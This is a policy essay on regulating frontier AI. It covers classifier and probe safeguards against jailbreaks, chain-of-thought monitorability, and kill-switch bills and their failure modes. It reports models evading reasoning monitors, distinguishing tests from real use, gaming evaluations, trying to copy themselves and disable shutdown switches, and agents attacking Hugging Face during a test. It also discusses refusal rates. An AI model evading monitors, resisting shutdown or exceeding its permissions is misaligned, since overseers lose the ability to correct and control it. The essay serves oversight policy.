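*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its model, Claude, from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote rules that, for example, allow explaining high-school chemistry but block explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. A model generated examples from these rules, and the researchers used the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier.

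In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic said the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of that size.

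A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a system that needs much less computation. An activation probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1 percent to computing.

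Suppose a service spends $100 million a year on inference. The 2026 paper compares four systems, giving each one's computing cost relative to the older design. If that design adds 23.7 percent, the comparison looks like this:

| System | Extra cost per year | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | Real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | $23.7 million | 18.7 | 0.073% |
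| Exchange classifier | $35.6 million | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | $6.6 million | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | $0.8 million | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last row is close to the $1 million that Anthropic's rounded figure implies. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent to 0.05 percent, when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper instead, which makes the improvement look larger.

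In January 2025, a company with thin profit margins could have plausibly argued that it couldn't afford $23.7 million, but a year later the price had fallen too far for that argument to work. A regulator that accepts a cost objection to a software safeguard should therefore make the exemption expire, perhaps after a year, and require new figures before renewing it. The price fell because one developer kept working on the problem, which a company with a permanent exemption would have had little reason to do.

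Not every developer can use the cheaper version, however. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents another developer's model can't install one. Sharma and colleagues also withheld some details of their method for security reasons, which makes it harder for competitors to copy. A small developer could fairly say that it can't yet use the cheap version, but it would have to explain why it couldn't use the one that costs $6.6 million on this scale. Both papers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Adding fraud or cyberattacks would require more training data and would probably cause more wrongful refusals.

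### A layer that depends on the model's design

A developer can add a classifier or an action log to a finished model, much as a power company adds a scrubber to a smokestack. A reasoning monitor depends on how the developer built and trained the model, even though it may look like another addition.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models. A hard problem may take more steps than one pass through the stack allows. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that the model then writes an intermediate result as text, reads it back and continues. This text is the model's chain of thought.

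*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use the text as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear there. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. The first reason is much more dependable, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, which may not include the incriminating part.

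A model could feed its internal results, long lists of numbers called vectors, straight back into its own layers instead of writing out its reasoning. Nobody can yet read those numbers reliably. OpenAI's Astra model does some of this. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that it uses looped transformers, which pass text through one block of layers several times before producing the next word. OpenAI said it had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

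OpenAI still found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade oversight, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in its technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so the decrease doesn't mean the model behaved worse overall.

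Changes other than looping can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues, 2026) found that better initial training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A rule to keep reasoning readable might therefore have to restrict training methods and model size as well as architecture.

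### Whether readable reasoning makes it a different model

A developer can argue that such a rule dictates the model's design, when a rule about controls should deal only with what the model produces. Looping saves computing, an obvious purpose unrelated to avoiding oversight. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. A developer that chose looping would therefore probably pass the hard-look test.

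A ban on looping also looks arbitrary. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the written reasoning. It adds computation before each word, but so does making an ordinary model larger. A developer can ask why the law would allow the larger model but forbid the looped one.

A strict rule that models' written reasoning must be preserved in its present form could prevent safer designs. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that training a model's reasoning directly would make some models better behaved, though somewhat harder to monitor. The rule would forbid that training.

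The regulator can reply that customers pay for answers and finished work. Writing out its reasoning doesn't turn a coding assistant into a different product, and few of its users know or care whether it loops. Even the best available control technology (BACT) test covers "production processes", so a rule about controls can reach how a plant makes its product. OpenAI limits looping to keep reasoning legible and calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, so it can hardly argue that readable reasoning is foreign to its product.

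A developer may also be able to offer nearly the same product with a model that is easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that, in earlier OpenAI research, a smaller model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing. If a developer can make this substitution, it is objecting to the extra computing that readable reasoning requires.

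For models like Astra, the regulator has the better argument. If the regulator treats the objection as one about cost, the developer has to produce figures. If looping halves the computing a service needs, a service that costs $100 million a year with looping would cost $200 million without it. If looping saves 90 percent, the same service would cost $1 billion. Spending $200 million a year might be reasonable if it allows oversight of an agent that can find unknown security flaws, while spending $1 billion might not be. If the regulator accepted the redefinition objection instead, nobody would have to work out which estimate was more accurate.

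The developer's argument is much stronger against a rule that covers every AI system. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins may never have produced written reasoning, and requiring it to reason in English would turn it into a different kind of system. A general-purpose model that reasoned entirely in vectors is a harder case, because its developer would have to start again with another design. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter and Cullen O'Keefe argue that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutability. A legislature could reasonably agree and prohibit such a model for dangerous uses. But that would be a decision about which designs to allow, and the legislature should make it openly instead of leaving an official to infer it from a duty to install monitors.

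### Turning readability into a rule

A regulator could limit a model's depth, meaning the number of calculations it can perform one after another before it has to write something. This would be a design standard that a developer could check before training. Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Choosing a depth limit is hard, though. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, discusses a proposed definition of AI that relies mainly on text. The definition allows up to 100,000 steps between pieces of readable text. One pass through GPT-3, an older model, takes about 400 steps, so the definition would permit about 250 passes. The deepest looped model the post mentions used 64. A limit that loose would restrict nobody, and the post quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving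 as saying that a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much.

Even doubling the number of layers may matter. The post cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing anything, which implies that doubling the layers would let it do tasks about six times as long. The post presents this figure as uncertain and says repeated layers are likely to add less than new ones.

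A performance standard would not dictate the architecture. The regulator could plant misbehaviour in test tasks and require the developer's monitor to catch a certain share of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores that are easier to compute. They measure legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer), and any capable language model can do the grading. But clear and complete reasoning in an ordinary task doesn't prove that a model would reveal a harmful plan, so these scores can't replace tests of the monitor itself.

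The standard could also damage what it measures if developers trained their models to score well, because the models might learn to write reassuring text that no longer reflected how they reached their decisions. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought directly could have this effect. The regulator would do better to test finished models and prohibit developers from using the scores as a training target.

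Nobody has yet settled what level of monitorability is enough, so a binding threshold would invite the objection that car makers raised about the crash-test dummy. Meanwhile, legislators could require the disclosures that Korbak and colleagues recommend, under which developers would publish monitorability results and explain any decision to use an architecture that makes reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's report on Astra shows that a developer can publish such results.

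*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate a model's internal reasoning into text that people can monitor. The developer could then add the translator without changing its architecture, so the redefinition objection would fail. This is still a research proposal, so it would not count as available under BACT.

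### Products that promise privacy or openness

Releasing a model's weights conflicts with monitoring because the developer can't make people who download the model run a classifier. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which have the weights and so can run classifiers and even probes. If the law required these companies to monitor, the infeasibility objection would remain only for copies that people run themselves.

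On a phone without a connection, a probe needs trivial computing to monitor a model, though a second classifier would take up memory and battery power. Deciding what the layer should do after it detects something is harder. Blocking the answer keeps the conversation on the phone, but reporting the user breaks the promise of privacy that made the product attractive, as in the dispute over scanning encrypted messages. A regulator that needs only to prevent harmful answers should accept a layer that only blocks them.

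Contracts that forbid a developer to keep customers' data do not prevent real-time blocking. If a law firm sends confidential files to a hosted model on the condition that the developer deletes them at once, a classifier can still check each exchange as it happens without storing the text. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs to carry forward only one number, a running average, as the model writes.

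The contract does conflict with a log that investigators can read weeks later, and with any check for patterns across many conversations. One compromise is to keep only the exchanges that the classifier blocks. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a service with 10 million requests a day would keep 5,000 of them. Customers would know in advance that the developer might keep a small part of their data, and most would never have any kept.

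Lawyers and hospitals have strong reasons for confidentiality that are unrelated to avoiding a safety rule. But a developer writes its own contracts, and it shouldn't be able to escape a monitoring duty by promising customers not to monitor them. The date of the promise helps show whether it was made to avoid the rule, as the purchase date did for the company that bought its coal seam years before applying for a permit. Contracts that predate the rule might justify time to renegotiate, but those signed afterward should carry little weight.

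### Why a feasible layer can fail

Astra is the clearest example of why feasibility and effectiveness need separate tests. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By September, Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, which made a reasoning monitor less dependable. OpenAI could still install and run the monitor, so a feasibility finding from March would still have been correct, but an effectiveness finding would have needed a new test.

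The best available control technology (BACT) procedure separates feasibility from effectiveness, since an authority removes infeasible controls before ranking the rest by how well they work. A developer that objects that monitors miss things is arguing about the ranking. If a monitoring layer catches 60 percent of dangerous actions, the developer has a reason to choose a better layer or add a second, but not to go without monitoring.

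The tests for feasibility and effectiveness also need different evidence. An engineer can establish feasibility by installing the layer and measuring its cost and delay. Effectiveness depends on how well the layer resists people trying to defeat it, so a regulator needs independent testers with enough time and skill. Cunningham and colleagues reported that no single jailbreak in their paid testing programme defeated their two-classifier system on every target question. Experts outside the programme later found one that did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

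Testers found one serious weakness in the newer, probe-based system in about 198,000 attempts. A second would have doubled its rate to about 10 per million, worse than the two-classifier system's 8.8 per million. The evidence that the newer system is safer is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it needs little compute.

A layer can also fail because of how a company installs it. In the 2025 tests, one report looked like a successful universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a flaw in its own setup. Participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this flaw.

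Testing is also getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A monitor that performs well in a staged test may therefore do worse with real users. Regulators could require developers to report failures after release and repeat the tests whenever they change the model substantially.

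Adding a second layer helps only if it catches harmful exchanges that the first one misses. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful exchanges will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 percent if they make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgments of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of layer.

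OpenAI has suggested supplementing its reasoning monitors with activation monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's probes show that developers can monitor activations for text about weapons with little compute, but not that a probe can recognise an agent's intention to exceed its instructions, which may look very different inside the model. A regulator could reasonably presume that activation monitoring is feasible for Astra but should not assume that it would catch what the reasoning monitor now misses. If no combination of layers catches enough, the developer may have to restrict what the model can do or stop running it.

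## Shutdown requirements

One developer has already had to turn off models that it hosts. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has great power over these models but no coherent rules for using it.

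After that, a developer would struggle to argue that shutting down a hosted model is infeasible. But Anthropic could not carry out the government's actual order, which was narrower. A developer that can't cut off only the targeted users may have to cut off everyone, so objecting that a targeted measure is infeasible can lead to a broader one.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

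- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers that technology to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company has to meet both the revenue and computing thresholds, although FindLaw presents them as alternatives. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

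The second condition seems to exclude a developer that only publishes its weights for download. Such a developer would have no duty to shut anything down, so it wouldn't need an infeasibility defence. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

That is slightly too broad, because the definition depends on how a company provides a model, not on whether the weights are public. A cloud company that earned $500 million from running someone else's open-weight model could be covered, and it could comply by stopping its own copies. Complying could be harder for a developer that hosts a model and also publishes the weights. It would have to be able to "shut down" the technology, which the bill doesn't define. Read literally, this could include copies on other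 people's computers. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the duty to copies the company controls.

The exclusion may also be temporary. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definition of a covered company within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account how developers make their weights available. If the Secretary extended the definition to developers that only publish weights, those developers would have a duty they could not perform and could challenge the regulation in court.

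### What a company would have to be able to do

Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate users' access and shut the technology down. The company would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that it or the department had identified as risky. Selective suspension is the most demanding of these requirements because the company has to recognise a pattern of use before suspending it.

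The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are not due until 180 days after. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before they knew what the department considered a good one.

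If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" occurred, the department could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Even in a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

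A company that violated an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the technology. But a developer earning $36.5 billion a year from a model earns $100 million a day, so it would lose more by shutting the model down than by paying the penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is the bill's better protection against such a developer.

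### Whether the Act excuses infeasibility

The Act has no feasibility exception. A company must carry out several of its duties during an emergency "as soon as practicable", but that phrase concerns timing. Good-faith efforts to comply can reduce a penalty but do not remove the duty. The Secretary must consider whether compliance costs would burden small businesses, but a company with $500 million in revenue would benefit little from this.

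The bill comes closest to offering an excuse in its clause on technical defects. A violation caused by a defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine test, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Suppose a company receives a shutdown order, finds that its switch doesn't work, and repairs it 29 days later. It could argue that it owes nothing, even though the model kept running throughout and the penalties could otherwise have reached $580 million. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the clause.

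The clause would not help a company that could never build the shutdown switch, because the company could not correct the defect. That choice is defensible for hosted models, since the company decides how to run them.

### Two other bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but he said the companies would be responsible for using it. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews, Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy called his own bill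 imperfect, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Paul objected to the mandate's breadth; he did not claim that a switch was impossible to build. The House bill's thresholds partly address his objection. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the bill as aimed at the developers of frontier models and the first companies to build systems on them, not at everyday users. A doctor would not need a switch, but a prescription tool built on a covered model could still stop working if someone else used their switch.

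Leaving the shutdown switch with the company weakens any complaint that an outsider controls its product. But the company most likely to know about a dangerous failure also has the most to lose by shutting down.

California's SB 1047 of 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The House bill applies later, because its revenue and hosting conditions depend on a company already having a commercial service. The earlier date is better for catching a model that misbehaves during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

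SB 1047 also addressed open-weight models. A California State Assembly committee's analysis explained that developers would need to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control", so downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. Developers therefore could not have objected that the bill required them to shut down copies on other people's computers. *California takes another crack at regulating AI* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, calling it too stringent and restrictive.

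### California's new recommendations

Two years later, Newsom's administration recommended a stronger shutdown power than the one in the bill he had vetoed. Its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposed that developers of large systems show they can shut down their models in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes this as a duty to develop verified protocols.

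Demonstrating a shutdown is much better than promising to maintain the ability to perform one. If the switch fails in a drill, the developer can repair it before anyone needs it. The regulator also learns whether a claim that shutdown is infeasible is true, and for which parts of the service.

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system itself. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction.

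The rule on least restrictive measures gives developers a good reason to build precise controls. If a developer can suspend one group of agents, the state should normally order only that, but a total shutdown may be the least restrictive measure available if the developer can only switch off the whole service.

None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

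### Where a shutdown can fail

In KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who studies deception in AI models, said of a shutdown switch that "no one actually knows what that technically would mean". He pointed out that a factory machine has one power source, while a language model can run in data centres around the world.

The objection that one physical button would not be enough is correct. A developer can instead send a software command to every server, though some commands may fail. If a service runs at 20 sites and each has an independent 99 percent chance of shutting down on command, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one keeps running. It would be safer for each server to need fresh permission every few minutes, so that a site that loses contact stops by itself. However, a fault in the permission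 system could then interrupt the service for everyone.

Cutting off an agent's access is a more selective way to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Although this is the seller's own claim, the product is good evidence that selective shutdown is available. The product would be less useful against an agent that had stolen another company's credentials, because the operator can't revoke those.

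An agent may also have left software on somebody else's server. If that software has to call the hosted model to decide what to do next, stopping inference will disable it. But an ordinary malicious program that the agent wrote would keep running without the model, so the developer would also have to warn the owners of the affected computers.

If somebody copies a model's weights, the developer can't shut down the copy. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in under seven minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than four and a half days, which gives staff time to notice. Chips that need a licence to run might eventually stop stolen copies, but secure versions still need research. For now, a shutdown duty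 depends heavily on a duty to protect the weights.

Even when a shutdown works as intended, it can disrupt other people's services that depend on the model. If a hospital uses a hosted model to sort urgent messages, it needs somewhere else to send them when the model stops. The House bill would have Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the department could require backup systems, among other measures. Backups cost money, and Bhargava expects opposition because building shutdown functions is costly and some existing technology lacks them. These objections concern cost and preparation, so companies should have to support them with figures and a timetable.

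### A model that interferes with the switch

Bergen's most serious concern is that a model might find and disable the shutdown software because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. He noted that in some recent attacks, models had reconfigured software inside the companies that ran them. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

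A developer can make it harder for a model to interfere with its off switch by keeping the switch on separate machines, with credentials that no model can use, and by letting staff cut the power if the software fails. Developers that let models manage their servers may find this separation inconvenient, but they can choose to keep it. A developer that gave a model control of its own off switch should not be able to claim afterwards that shutdown was infeasible.

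Separation may still fail against a model that can find unknown security flaws. This risk is a reason to test the switch against an attacking model, and perhaps not to run a model that keeps defeating it, but it doesn't show that the developer can't install a switch.

### Who decides, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill settles who would use it by giving the emergency power to Homeland Security. It only partly settles what would be shut off, because it does not define "shut down".

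The third is the hardest. A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes a model concealing any "action" from a monitor, regardless of how much harm results, so a coding agent that hid a failed test might qualify. The department's response would have to be proportionate, but the company would have to comply while disputing whether it was.

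The triggers may also be too narrow. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A court should probably treat an attack on an outside company as no longer part of the test, but the bill would be better if it made this explicit. The emergency power also applies only after an incident has occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to Commerce's awkward use of export law against Anthropic, but that order was about what the models could do, so the Act would not clearly have authorised it.

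A government switch is also a target for attackers. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents an extreme version of this worry. A less dramatic version is that somebody who stole the right credentials could turn off a model that thousands of businesses used. Requiring two authorised people to approve a full shutdown would reduce that risk but cause some delay.

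The sponsors reply that the bill leaves developers free to build what they like. Lieu compared it to car crash testing and said it would not slow companies' model development. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, added that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". This is a fair answer to people who think the bill would hold back the industry, since customers may trust a product more if somebody can stop it. It doesn't address Bergen's doubt that a shutdown switch would work. A better answer to him is that a switch that stops most failures is worth having even if it can't stop them all.

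### A hosted agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that runs on the company's servers and spends hours moving customers' records between databases. Under the best available control technology (BACT) test, a shutdown control would count as available, because companies already sell one and Anthropic has withdrawn whole models. The company could still show that a particular control didn't suit its system. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a transfer might delete a record from one database before writing it to the other. Engineers can prevent this by having the agent save its progress and finish or undo each transfer before it stops. Shutdown would still be feasible, though this fix takes work and may delay it by a few seconds.

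The redefinition objection is even weaker, because an agent with a kill switch does the same work as before until somebody stops it. TechTarget reports that some customers already want kill-switch provisions in their contracts, partly because they can't unplug a system that runs on a vendor's servers. A company that sold those customers a switch would struggle to convince a regulator that adding one makes its system a different product.

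A company might object to a shutdown requirement because its agent has to run without interruption, for instance to help balance an electricity grid. That need is real and independent of any wish to avoid the rule. But a grid operator already needs a plan for when the agent breaks down, and the company can use the same plan when it has to turn the agent off.

### An open-weight model

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so fining it daily for failing to do so would achieve nothing. But that obstacle exists only because the developer chose to publish them, so a regulator has to decide whether giving up control over the weights is part of the product's purpose or a choice the law may prohibit.

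The developer has a better argument here than in most redefinition disputes, because some people want open weights so that no one else can switch the model off. A foreign hospital that lost access to Anthropic's models in June could reasonably decide to run its next model itself. It would want reliable access, not a way around a safety rule, and a model that its developer could still disable would not provide that. The developer's reason would probably pass the hard-look test.

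But it is a reason for publishing the model, and the developer could run the same weights on its own servers to answer the same questions. Remote shutdown defeats the product's purpose if the product is defined as "a model that its users control", but if it is defined as the model itself, the loss of control results from one way of distributing it. A court applying BACT might accept the first definition, but a legislature can decide that some models are too dangerous for anyone to release in a way that can't be reversed.

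It should use that power sparingly. Most open-weight models will never cause a catastrophe, and a blanket ban would deprive researchers and small companies of tools they can inspect and adapt. A ban would also achieve less if people could download an equally capable model from abroad. Lieu's office notes that Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are quickly catching up with American ones.

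A legislature could instead require developers of the most capable models to host them for perhaps six months before publishing the weights. During that time the developer could shut the model down, and independent testers could look for dangerous abilities. If they found none, the developer could publish the weights. If they found that the model could help someone design a biological weapon, and that further training easily removed its refusals, the developer would have to keep it hosted or withdraw it. Open-weight developers would lose some customers because of the delay, and testers might miss something. But the developer would know the test results before deciding whether to give up control of the model.
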